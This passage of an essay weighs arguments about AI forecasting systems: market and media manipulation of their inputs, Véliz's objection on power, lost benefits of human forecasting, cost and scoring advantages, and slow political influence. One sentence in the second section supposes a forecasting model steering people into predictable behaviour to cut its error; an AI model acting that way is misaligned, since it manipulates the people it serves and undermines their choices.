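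Wide use of AI forecasts also gives people a reason to interfere with them. Some of the best AI forecasters start from prediction-market prices, so someone who pushes up the price in a small market also pushes up the AI forecasts. A newspaper might then report that each confirms the other. Others might plant misleading articles for the systems to find. Bettors have already threatened journalists over information that would lose them money, and a company or a government could bias its own system. Alexander argues that biased forecasters will lose money to unbiased ones in the markets. That is a reasonable defence where the market is busy, but few people bet on the local effects of a policy.

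### Power, practice and price

The philosopher Carissa Véliz, author of *Prophecy* (2026), makes a more basic objection. Harford quotes her argument that you can be certain where someone will be tomorrow only if you make them be there. Whoever controls both the forecast and people's choices can make the forecast more accurate by limiting the choices. This can happen in Perdomo and colleagues' mathematics, where the model with the smallest error may be one that steers people into predictable behaviour. Harford adds that very powerful companies control the systems. The objection is strong for a lender that refuses a loan because of its own forecast, or for police who watch the people they have scored. It is weaker for a public election forecast, which gives nobody power over voters.

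Harford also thinks people lose something when a machine forecasts for them, as students do when an AI writes their essays. Scenario planning makes experts and decision makers think about unlikely events together. He cites research by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes which found that taking part in forecasting tournaments reduces political polarisation. Both benefits come from doing the work, so a more accurate machine would not supply them. But this is a reason for people to keep forecasting, and they can still use a machine if they write down their own number before they look at its forecast.

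Defenders of AI forecasting reply that the usual alternative is no forecast at all. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, so only a few institutions hire one, for a few questions. An AI forecast costs $8 and takes five minutes, so a newspaper reader can check a charity's promise, and a ministry can ask about every project it funds. Because each answer is a probability with a date, the ministry can later score hundreds of them, which it can't do with an adviser's opinion that a project is "promising". This is a strong case for short-term questions. A 7% forecast for 2040 costs the same and looks just as precise, but the ministry can't score it until 2040.

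Alexander doubts that easily available AI forecasts will quickly change politics. He sees well-informed people post claims online that they could have corrected by taking a moment to ask an AI, and he expects them to neglect forecasts too. He is more hopeful that forecasts will have a gradual effect if the systems make several accurate public predictions over the next decade.
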